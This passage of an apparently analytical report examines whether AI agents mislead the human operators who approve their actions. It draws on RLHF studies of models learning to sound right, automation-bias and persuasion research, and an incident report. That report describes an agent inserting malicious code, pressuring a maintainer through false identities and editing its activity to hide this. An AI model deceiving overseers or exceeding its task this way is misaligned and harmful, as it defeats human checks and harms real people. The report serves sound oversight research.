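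Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Each story question had two possible answers, and 35 experienced readers were given the story and three minutes to judge the model's answer to each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

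For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots and a specific one based on judgements of this kind of answer. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students tended to check a program.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they accepted before and after RLHF |
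|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent at least as much time as before, so they weren't being lazy. Before RLHF, the story model's explanations sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, its explanations were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. The programs became harder to read but passed the tests the students wrote.

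In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training was not ordinary, so the result is not the proof it first seemed to be that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. The story model could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward could not depend on whether it did, so it could only learn to sound right.

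Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three conditions, stories with the general reward. They used full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked it to reason first, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy, so the cuts alone cannot account for the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

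Their critique refutes the claim that standard RLHF produced these effects, so it is a mistake to cite the 2024 figures as a measure of what normal training does. But the evaluators, who had access to the stories, still accepted many more wrong answers from the model that had learned to sound right.

Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because people who supervise models often can't check long documents. This is an unconvincing account of how careful developers train models, but it fits an operator who reads an agent's explanation and never opens the record fairly well. If a company trained its agent on its operators' clicks on "approve", the reward would come from people who hadn't seen the record, much as the study's evaluators hadn't seen the story. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback from users, rather than from paid annotators, has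 already led production systems to mislead people.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. It compares models before and after RLHF on several tests, including one set in a marketplace, and reports that the training made them more indifferent to the truth. The models in its RLHF comparison, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, were small and are now old. Developers can also train agents to report honestly, which counteracts this effect, so the net effect in a current agent is unknown.

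### Concealment

An agent conceals something when it has accurate information and hides it because the truth would interfere with what it is trying to do. This motive is hard to establish, since the agent's own explanation of its motives may also be unfaithful. Sometimes the agent's behaviour makes the motive clearer, as when it alters the evidence after somebody has questioned it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded this in July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise on seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent.

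That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by proposing a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then researched the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, and created false identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found out because its security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic.

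Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes its behaviour largely to persistence at a hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions also led agents to believe they had to exceed the task's intended limits to succeed, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it thought it was in an exercise, it may have treated the maintainer as part of it, which would make the deception less sinister, although the maintainer was a real person.

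The maintainer was not persuaded and refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

This case resembles an approval step more than the Replit deletion or the Mac infection does, because the code could not enter the project unless a person approved it. But the maintainer was dealing with strangers on a public website, where suspicion is normal. An operator who gets a request from the company's own agent, after months of requests that have been fine, has much less reason to be suspicious. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that such an operator would refuse too.

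## Overreliance on automated recommendations

Premise 2 is that operators rely on agents' recommendations instead of checking them. Psychologists had studied this habit for decades, mainly in pilots and doctors, before language models were used to handle invoices. They have good evidence that people follow bad automated advice even when they have better information in front of them. They know less about how often skipped checks are the cause. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice.

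### What counts as automation bias

In automation bias, a recommendation replaces one's own search for evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a psychologist's report on experiments for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds:

- A commission error is following an automated directive without verifying it, or in spite of other information that contradicts it. The invoice agent asks to pay a new account, and the operator approves without opening the email the number came from.
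- An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated system did not report it. Suppose the agent pays most invoices by itself and flags only the odd ones. The operator studies the two it flagged today and never looks at the fraudulent one among the other 38.

Approval steps mostly create a risk of commission errors, because the operator is responding to a proposal. Omission errors can still occur, for instance when the agent leaves the bank's "no match" result out of its request and the operator doesn't look for it.

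Complacency is failing to monitor the agent. An operator who has stopped opening the agent's log is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Complacency often leads to omission errors, but an operator can make a commission error while paying close attention, by noticing that the evidence conflicts and siding with the agent. Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues) describes automation bias as a belief that technology is more capable than it is. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-relying on a system, even in the face of contradictory information. The second definition is more useful for approval steps because a company can observe its operators' behaviour more easily than their beliefs.

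Automation bias can occur without high trust. Aroyo and colleagues recount an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made strange requests. Participants rated the erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked, even when this meant damaging property or leaking information. Survey responses in which operators express doubts about their agent are therefore poor evidence that they check its work.

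Following a system without checking it can also be sensible. If an agent names files correctly 99 times in 100 and a wrong name wastes only a few seconds, the operator can reasonably accept some wrong names rather than review every one. So a count of accepted errors does not by itself demonstrate bias. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to give people a better source of information that takes almost no time or effort to consult, and see whether they use it.

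### Experiments in the cockpit

Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review of theory and earlier studies. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse", and argued that misuse can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They also warned that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation and when. Lee and See describe a well-known case of misuse, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, in *Trust in Automation* (2004). The ship's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

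We can't tell from an accident like that whether the same crew would have done better without the automation. In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also saw messages in a corner of the screen from an automated aid, which announced these events and recommended a response.

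The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six, and gave a wrong directive for the other six.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
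| Events missed, of the six at which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong directives, although an accurate gauge on the same screen showed that each one was wrong. Only one student resisted all six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

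Reasonable deference can't explain this, because the better source was readily available and the students knew it was better. Exaggerated trust doesn't explain it well either, because the students on average underrated the aid, estimating that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong directives did make fewer errors of both kinds, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more. But these are only correlations, and a student who had caught several bad directives would naturally estimate that there were more of them.

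The aid still improved the students' overall score. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled well and lost about 6 on the dozen it got wrong. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it got roughly one event in five wrong. But this calculation counts every event equally, so a better average is weak evidence that an aid is worth using when one mistaken approval can cost €18,400 and a correct one saves a minute.

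Professional pilots can also rely too heavily on automated warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A fire warning puts more pressure on people to act fast than an invoice usually does, although an agent can create some pressure by mentioning a late fee.

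Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people rely too much on automated recommendations. People avoid mental effort where they can. They tend to work less hard in a group, and may treat the computer as a member of the group. They may also defer to the computer as an authority, or doubt themselves when they have not been following events closely. If people work less hard when they share a task, adding a second person might not help. Skitka tested this with 144 students who worked either alone or in pairs. Some were also told they must verify every directive from the computer, or saw the word "Verify" beside each one.

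None of these three measures reduced either kind of error. Training that explained the two errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. Students with this training followed 2.59 of the six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The failure of the other three measures should worry a company that plans to add a second approver or print "please check carefully" on the request. However, the second person in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so a colleague with no other work might have caught more errors.

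### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine offers a closer comparison to an approval step, because a doctor usually has to weigh a recommendation. In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice can lead them to abandon correct judgements. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites an example from cardiology in which clinicians, in a quarter of cases, accepted an automated reading that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

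*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

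| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists could do without the advice. A company has the same problem with its operators, since careful and careless operators both click "approve" on a harmless request.

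The drop looks larger than the damage from wrong suggestions because it compares them with correct ones, so part of it comes from losing good advice. Measuring the effect of bad advice alone requires a comparison with people who get no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports such a comparison with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, and incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the level without support. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more as the advice gets harder to verify.

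Unlike the cockpit aid and the mammogram ratings, a language model gives reasons for its recommendations, and researchers have begun to run randomised trials with doctors who consult one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes during the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional resources. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by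 trained doctors.

Reviewers scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors.

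These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the second group had no planted error. If the errors in the other cases did not affect performance on these three, the adjusted drop in the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The effect on those who did was therefore probably even larger.

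This is strong evidence that capable, trained people do worse with a wrong recommendation than with a right one. It is weaker evidence for premise 2 as worded. The trial had no group without advice, and it scored the doctors' answers without establishing how they reached them. A doctor who copied the recommendation and one who checked it carefully but was still persuaded would both have counted as misled. The difference matters in practice because the first doctor needs a reason to check, while the second needs better information.

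*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce overreliance on AI recommendations. In the study, 72 trained doctors reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

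The doctors evidently could do better on the same cases with the same bad advice, so at least some of the harm was avoidable. But when they saw a red light, they may have either investigated more carefully or simply discarded the advice it marked. If they simply discarded it, they were relying on one automated recommendation instead of another. That might still be an improvement, provided the models behind the traffic light don't make the same mistakes as the first model.

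### When people ignore good advice

Overreliance is harder to fix because people sometimes trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Lee and See describe an older case in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

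Doctors may also fail to use good advice from a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the results of a trial with 50 doctors from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Doctors with access to a model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so a doctor who had copied its answers would probably have done better than the typical participant.

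Some of the doctors may have seen good advice and rejected it, but others may have asked the model poor questions or not asked it at all. So the trial is better evidence that people fail to benefit from good advice than that they distrust it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which access to GPT-4 did modestly improve doctors' performance.

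Evidence from real clinics also gives some reason to doubt that doctors just copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who did not. An automated classifier could distinguish the two sets barely better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's text, and it does suggest that the doctors were not pasting it in. But a doctor who accepts a correct assessment without checking it may well write the same note as one who worked it out, so the result is little guide to what would happen if the chatbot were wrong.

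*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, starts from the finding that operators often both underuse automated aids and rely on them too much. The same operator might approve an AI agent's payments without checking them and needlessly redo spreadsheets it had completed correctly.

Which mistake is more common seems to depend on the system's record and on how much work it takes to disagree. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. Nearly all of these conditions are present when an agent that has handled invoices well for months tells an employee at the end of a shift that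 an account is confirmed.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing errors pushes people towards rejecting automated recommendations, but this does not always happen. Aroyo and colleagues describe a realistic staged emergency, run by Robinette and colleagues, in which participants strongly tended to follow a robot that had already malfunctioned rather than the emergency signs. The results may differ because choosing either of two forecasts takes the same effort, while people in an emergency want immediate direction, which the robot supplied. An approval request is more like the emergency in this respect. The agent has already prepared the payment, so approving it takes one click, while refusing it means finding another way to pay the supplier. Overreliance is therefore probably the more common error on approval screens, although none of these experiments tested one.

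### Leniency and poor discrimination

Two operators can approve the same number of harmful requests for different reasons. One sees the warning signs but approves doubtful cases anyway, while the other can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, distinguishes the two by also counting how many harmless requests each operator refuses.

In the theory's simplest version, each request gives the operator an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmless requests vary around a low average and harmful ones around a higher average, both in bell curves of the same width. The operator refuses everything above some threshold. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and it describes how well the operator discriminates:

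d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% gives zero, larger shares give positive numbers, and smaller shares give negative ones.

Suppose an operator refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is about 2.49. After a few quiet months, the operator refuses only 1% of harmless requests. If the operator has only become more lenient, d′ is still 2.49. Because z(0.01) is −2.326, the z-value for harmful requests must now be about 0.16, a catch rate of about 56%. If the operator actually catches only 30%, d′ has fallen to about 1.80, and leniency can't account for the whole decline in the catch rate.

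| Invented operator | Harmful requests refused, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 990 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | About 50 | 2.49 |
| More lenient | About 5.6 | About 10 | 2.49 |
| More lenient and worse at discriminating | 3 | About 10 | 1.80 |

Leniency is sometimes the right choice. The more lenient operator with a d′ of 2.49 wrongly refuses about 40 fewer requests but approves about 2.4 more harmful ones. This is an improvement if a harmful approval does less damage than about 17 wrongful refusals, as might be true when the agent is renaming files. Leniency is a serious mistake when the agent is making payments to new accounts.

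When leniency is the problem, operators already have the information they need to do better, so the company needs to get them to act on weaker suspicions. It can tell them which mistakes are expensive, require a phone call before any payment to a new account, or stop rewarding them for clearing the queue quickly.

An instruction to be strict helps much less when the operator is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With a d′ of 1.80, catching 8 of the 10 harmful requests again would mean refusing about 17% of the harmless ones, or nearly 170 requests instead of 50. Colleagues would soon complain, and the operator would become less strict. This operator needs better evidence, such as the last paid account number displayed next to the new one, or enough time to open the email the agent took the new number from. A misleading explanation is likely to lower d′, because it makes harmful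 requests in particular look more like harmless ones. An operator who clicks without reading has a d′ of zero, so changing the threshold won't help until they start reading.

The experiments do not always show which of the two problems a remedy has fixed. After Skitka's training, students followed fewer wrong directives, but this might have been because they read the gauges more closely or because they were just less obedient. If they were just less obedient, they would also have ignored more correct directives. A company evaluating its own training therefore has to count wrongful refusals as well as harmful approvals.

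It also needs more than ten harmful requests. An operator whose true catch rate is 56% will catch three or fewer out of ten about 9% of the time by chance. Most companies will see too few real frauds to tell a lenient operator from one who can't recognise fraud.

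## Why fluent and confident wording is believed

Premise 3 is that a fluent, confident explanation makes operators rely more on an agent even when the explanation is wrong. This includes the claim that people find a statement more credible because of how it reads, whatever it says. A researcher can test this claim by changing only the form of a statement and keeping its content the same.

Suppose an invoice agent writes "I am certain this is the supplier's account" instead of "this is probably the supplier's account". The change in wording also changes the information the operator receives, because the agent is reporting how reliable it considers its answer. If agents that write "certain" are right more often, the operator should believe them more.

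### Ease of reading

Fluency is the ease with which people read and understand a text. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested its effect on belief by changing only the colour of the letters. In the study, 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements were in colours that stood out well against the white background, such as blue and red, and others were in paler ones, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the paler statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

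The colour of the letters has no bearing on where a city is, so the content of the claims can't explain the result. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* gives the usual explanation, which is that people judge a claim by both its content and how easy it feels to process. This is often reasonable, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But colour contrast and repetition also make a claim easier to process, and people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause.

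The effect of colour was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) varied the contrast again in two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the text was easier to process, but they did not judge those statements truer. After combining their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

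Colour is also a poor stand-in for an agent's prose. In a closer comparison, a 2010 experiment, people judged concretely worded trivia more believable than abstractly worded trivia. For example, "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play *Miss Sara Sampson*" seemed truer than "The play *Miss Sara Sampson* is by the poet C. Dickens", although both are false. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, but the experiment had only 46 participants. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated it with guidance from the original researchers and about five times as many people. The differences were 0.08 in person and 0.11 online, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

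There is much better evidence that repetition makes a claim more believable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with about 31,000 participants and finds that repeating a statement raises its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, after correction for publication bias. Most of the studies had not registered their plans in advance, which is a weakness, but the estimate did not differ significantly with study quality. An agent has many chances to repeat a claim. If it writes "account confirmed" in its plan, its progress notes and its approval request, the operator will have read the same unsupported claim three times.

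Good prose alone probably does little to make a harmful request look safer than a harmless one. Current language models write nearly everything in easily readable prose, so both kinds of request should benefit about equally. In terms of signal detection theory, this would make operators more lenient without making them worse at telling the two apart. One likely exception is when an agent summarises a fraudster's email. The original may contain odd phrasing or a clumsy excuse that would alert an experienced bookkeeper. A tidy three-sentence summary removes those warning signs, which makes the request harder to distinguish from an honest one.

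### The form of a reason

An explanation may also persuade people just by having the form of an explanation. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment conducted at a university copying machine. A researcher asked people who were about to use the machine to let the researcher go first. Some people heard no reason, and some heard that the researcher was in a rush. Others heard only that the researcher had to make copies, which was no reason to go first.

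When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the favour was large, the empty reason made no difference. Agreement was 24% without a reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one.

The result for large favours may not apply to large payments. If people examine a reason when more is at stake, an operator might accept "renaming these files because they need new names" and still question a weak reason for sending €18,400 to a new account. In the experiment, however, a large favour was one that took more of the person's time. Approving a payment takes one click, whether the amount is €18 or €18,400, and the money belongs to the company. An operator with a long queue may therefore experience a large payment as a small request. The experiment also measured only compliance, since nobody had to believe anything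 to let a stranger go first.

A misleading explanation from an agent usually gives a reason that would justify the action if it were true. For example, "I have confirmed the new account" would be a good reason to pay. Operators who are careful enough to reject empty reasons could still believe an explanation like this.

### Length and expressed certainty

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording using answers written by language models. They showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants lacked expert knowledge of the topics, so they had to judge largely from the explanation.

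Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Participants could not see that probability. The researchers measured how well each separated right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

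| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's own probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People reading the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models had usable information about which was which. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, people's AUCs correspond to a d′ between about 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 1.80 for the worst of the three invented operators in the earlier example. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

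In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models express different levels of certainty about the same answers. Explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and gave long reasons, short reasons or none. Each step up in expressed certainty made participants more confident in the answer, for all three models. Longer explanations also made them more confident. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants' AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, so the extra words did not help them recognise mistakes.

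The experiment did not hold content perfectly constant. In one question, the model had to identify what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. When the researchers asked for an unsure version of the long explanation, the model added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. This argument is bad, but it may have lowered confidence more than the phrase "not completely sure" would have alone. Comparisons of length have a similar problem because longer explanations usually contain more reasons, although those reasons evidently weren't much use to participants.

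Participants also had little besides the wording to judge by. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. An operator with an invoice can check the record or phone the supplier, so the agent's tone should matter less. But people don't always use better evidence when they have it. The students in Skitka's study followed a faulty aid despite accurate gauges on the same screen.

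Expressed certainty can help people when it matches the model's own probability. Steyvers and colleagues picked out the cases in which it happened to match, with "I am sure" for high probabilities and "I am not sure" for low ones. People distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in these cases than with the models' ordinary explanations. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they didn't know enough to improve on the model's. An operator who also knew too little to correct the model could still refuse the payment or ask a colleague.

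This makes expressed certainty a more serious problem than coloured letters. A company can't simply train its operators to ignore how certain an agent sounds, because they would then miss a useful warning when the agent expresses doubt. But as long as operators respond to expressed certainty, an attacker who controls the agent's output can easily add "I am sure" to a false explanation.

### Humanlike manner and authority

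OWASP and several companies that explain its list treat anthropomorphism as a main cause of misplaced trust. On this view, an agent that has a name, sounds friendly and writes "I" gets some of the trust people would give a helpful colleague. Researchers have tested this with large samples, and most of the results don't support it.

In the broadest test, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a human name and face, wrote informally, varied its response time and expressed warmth and empathy. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and stuck to the facts.

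Participants rated the humanlike version 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale and sent it more messages. They then played a game for real rewards in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. The two groups entrusted almost the same amount (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and further tests ruled out even a fairly small effect.

Some countries differed from this average. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with the human name, face and informal style but without the added warmth. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. They suggest that trust did not rise overall because people did not consider the humanlike chatbot more competent or intelligent than the other one. They also warn that the results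 may not extend to high-stakes subjects, which would include large payments.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, because it kept the answers identical. Its 2,165 American participants asked a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. The chatbot introduced each answer with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

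The voice made people rate the answers as more accurate. The word "I" had no overall effect. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Neither change affected how trustworthy people considered the system overall, and neither had a general effect on whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. Whether people would check is the measure closest to an operator's choice, although people who say they would check may not do so.

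People who saw the system as more human did rate it as more trustworthy. This correlation may explain why designers and security companies consider anthropomorphism so important. But it doesn't show that making the system more humanlike would increase trust, since people who like a chatbot may rate it highly on everything.

Seeming competent raises trust in a chatbot more than seeming warm does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Among the 58 people in this part of the study, going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same increase in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed.

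If these results carry over to approvals, companies should worry more about an agent that sounds competent than one that sounds friendly. However, Kadambi and colleagues varied the quality of the chatbot's answers along with its manner. The minimally competent chatbot was less coherent and less capable, so people were right to trust it less. Most of the increase in trust also came between minimal and medium competence, so making an already capable agent sound more expert might add little.

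### What persuasion experiments measure

A compromised agent may try to persuade the operator, so its skill in argument matters too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current models with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how much the conversations shifted opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

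| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The gap narrowed but did not close when they were coached with a tool that showed what the AI would have written.

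The AI wrote far more than the human persuaders, and much faster. Its average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the coached debaters were as persuasive as it was. The AI's advantage did not come from a confident tone. It used fewer emphatic words than the humans, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead.

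Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). This suggests that operators may not notice invented evidence in an explanation. But the limit reduced the AI's speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't establish which of them mattered. The researchers had also told the models to persuade by providing information, and another strategy might have worked differently.

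In the fourth experiment, persuasion affected what people did with real money, although the amounts were small. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Some of the differences between winning an approval and changing an opinion or winning a donation should protect the operator. Unlike the merits of a policy, the question of whether an account belongs to a supplier can be settled with a phone call. The policy conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes, which gave the AI time to make many claims. An operator may spend only a few seconds reading three sentences, and a payment request with 37 factual claims would look strange.

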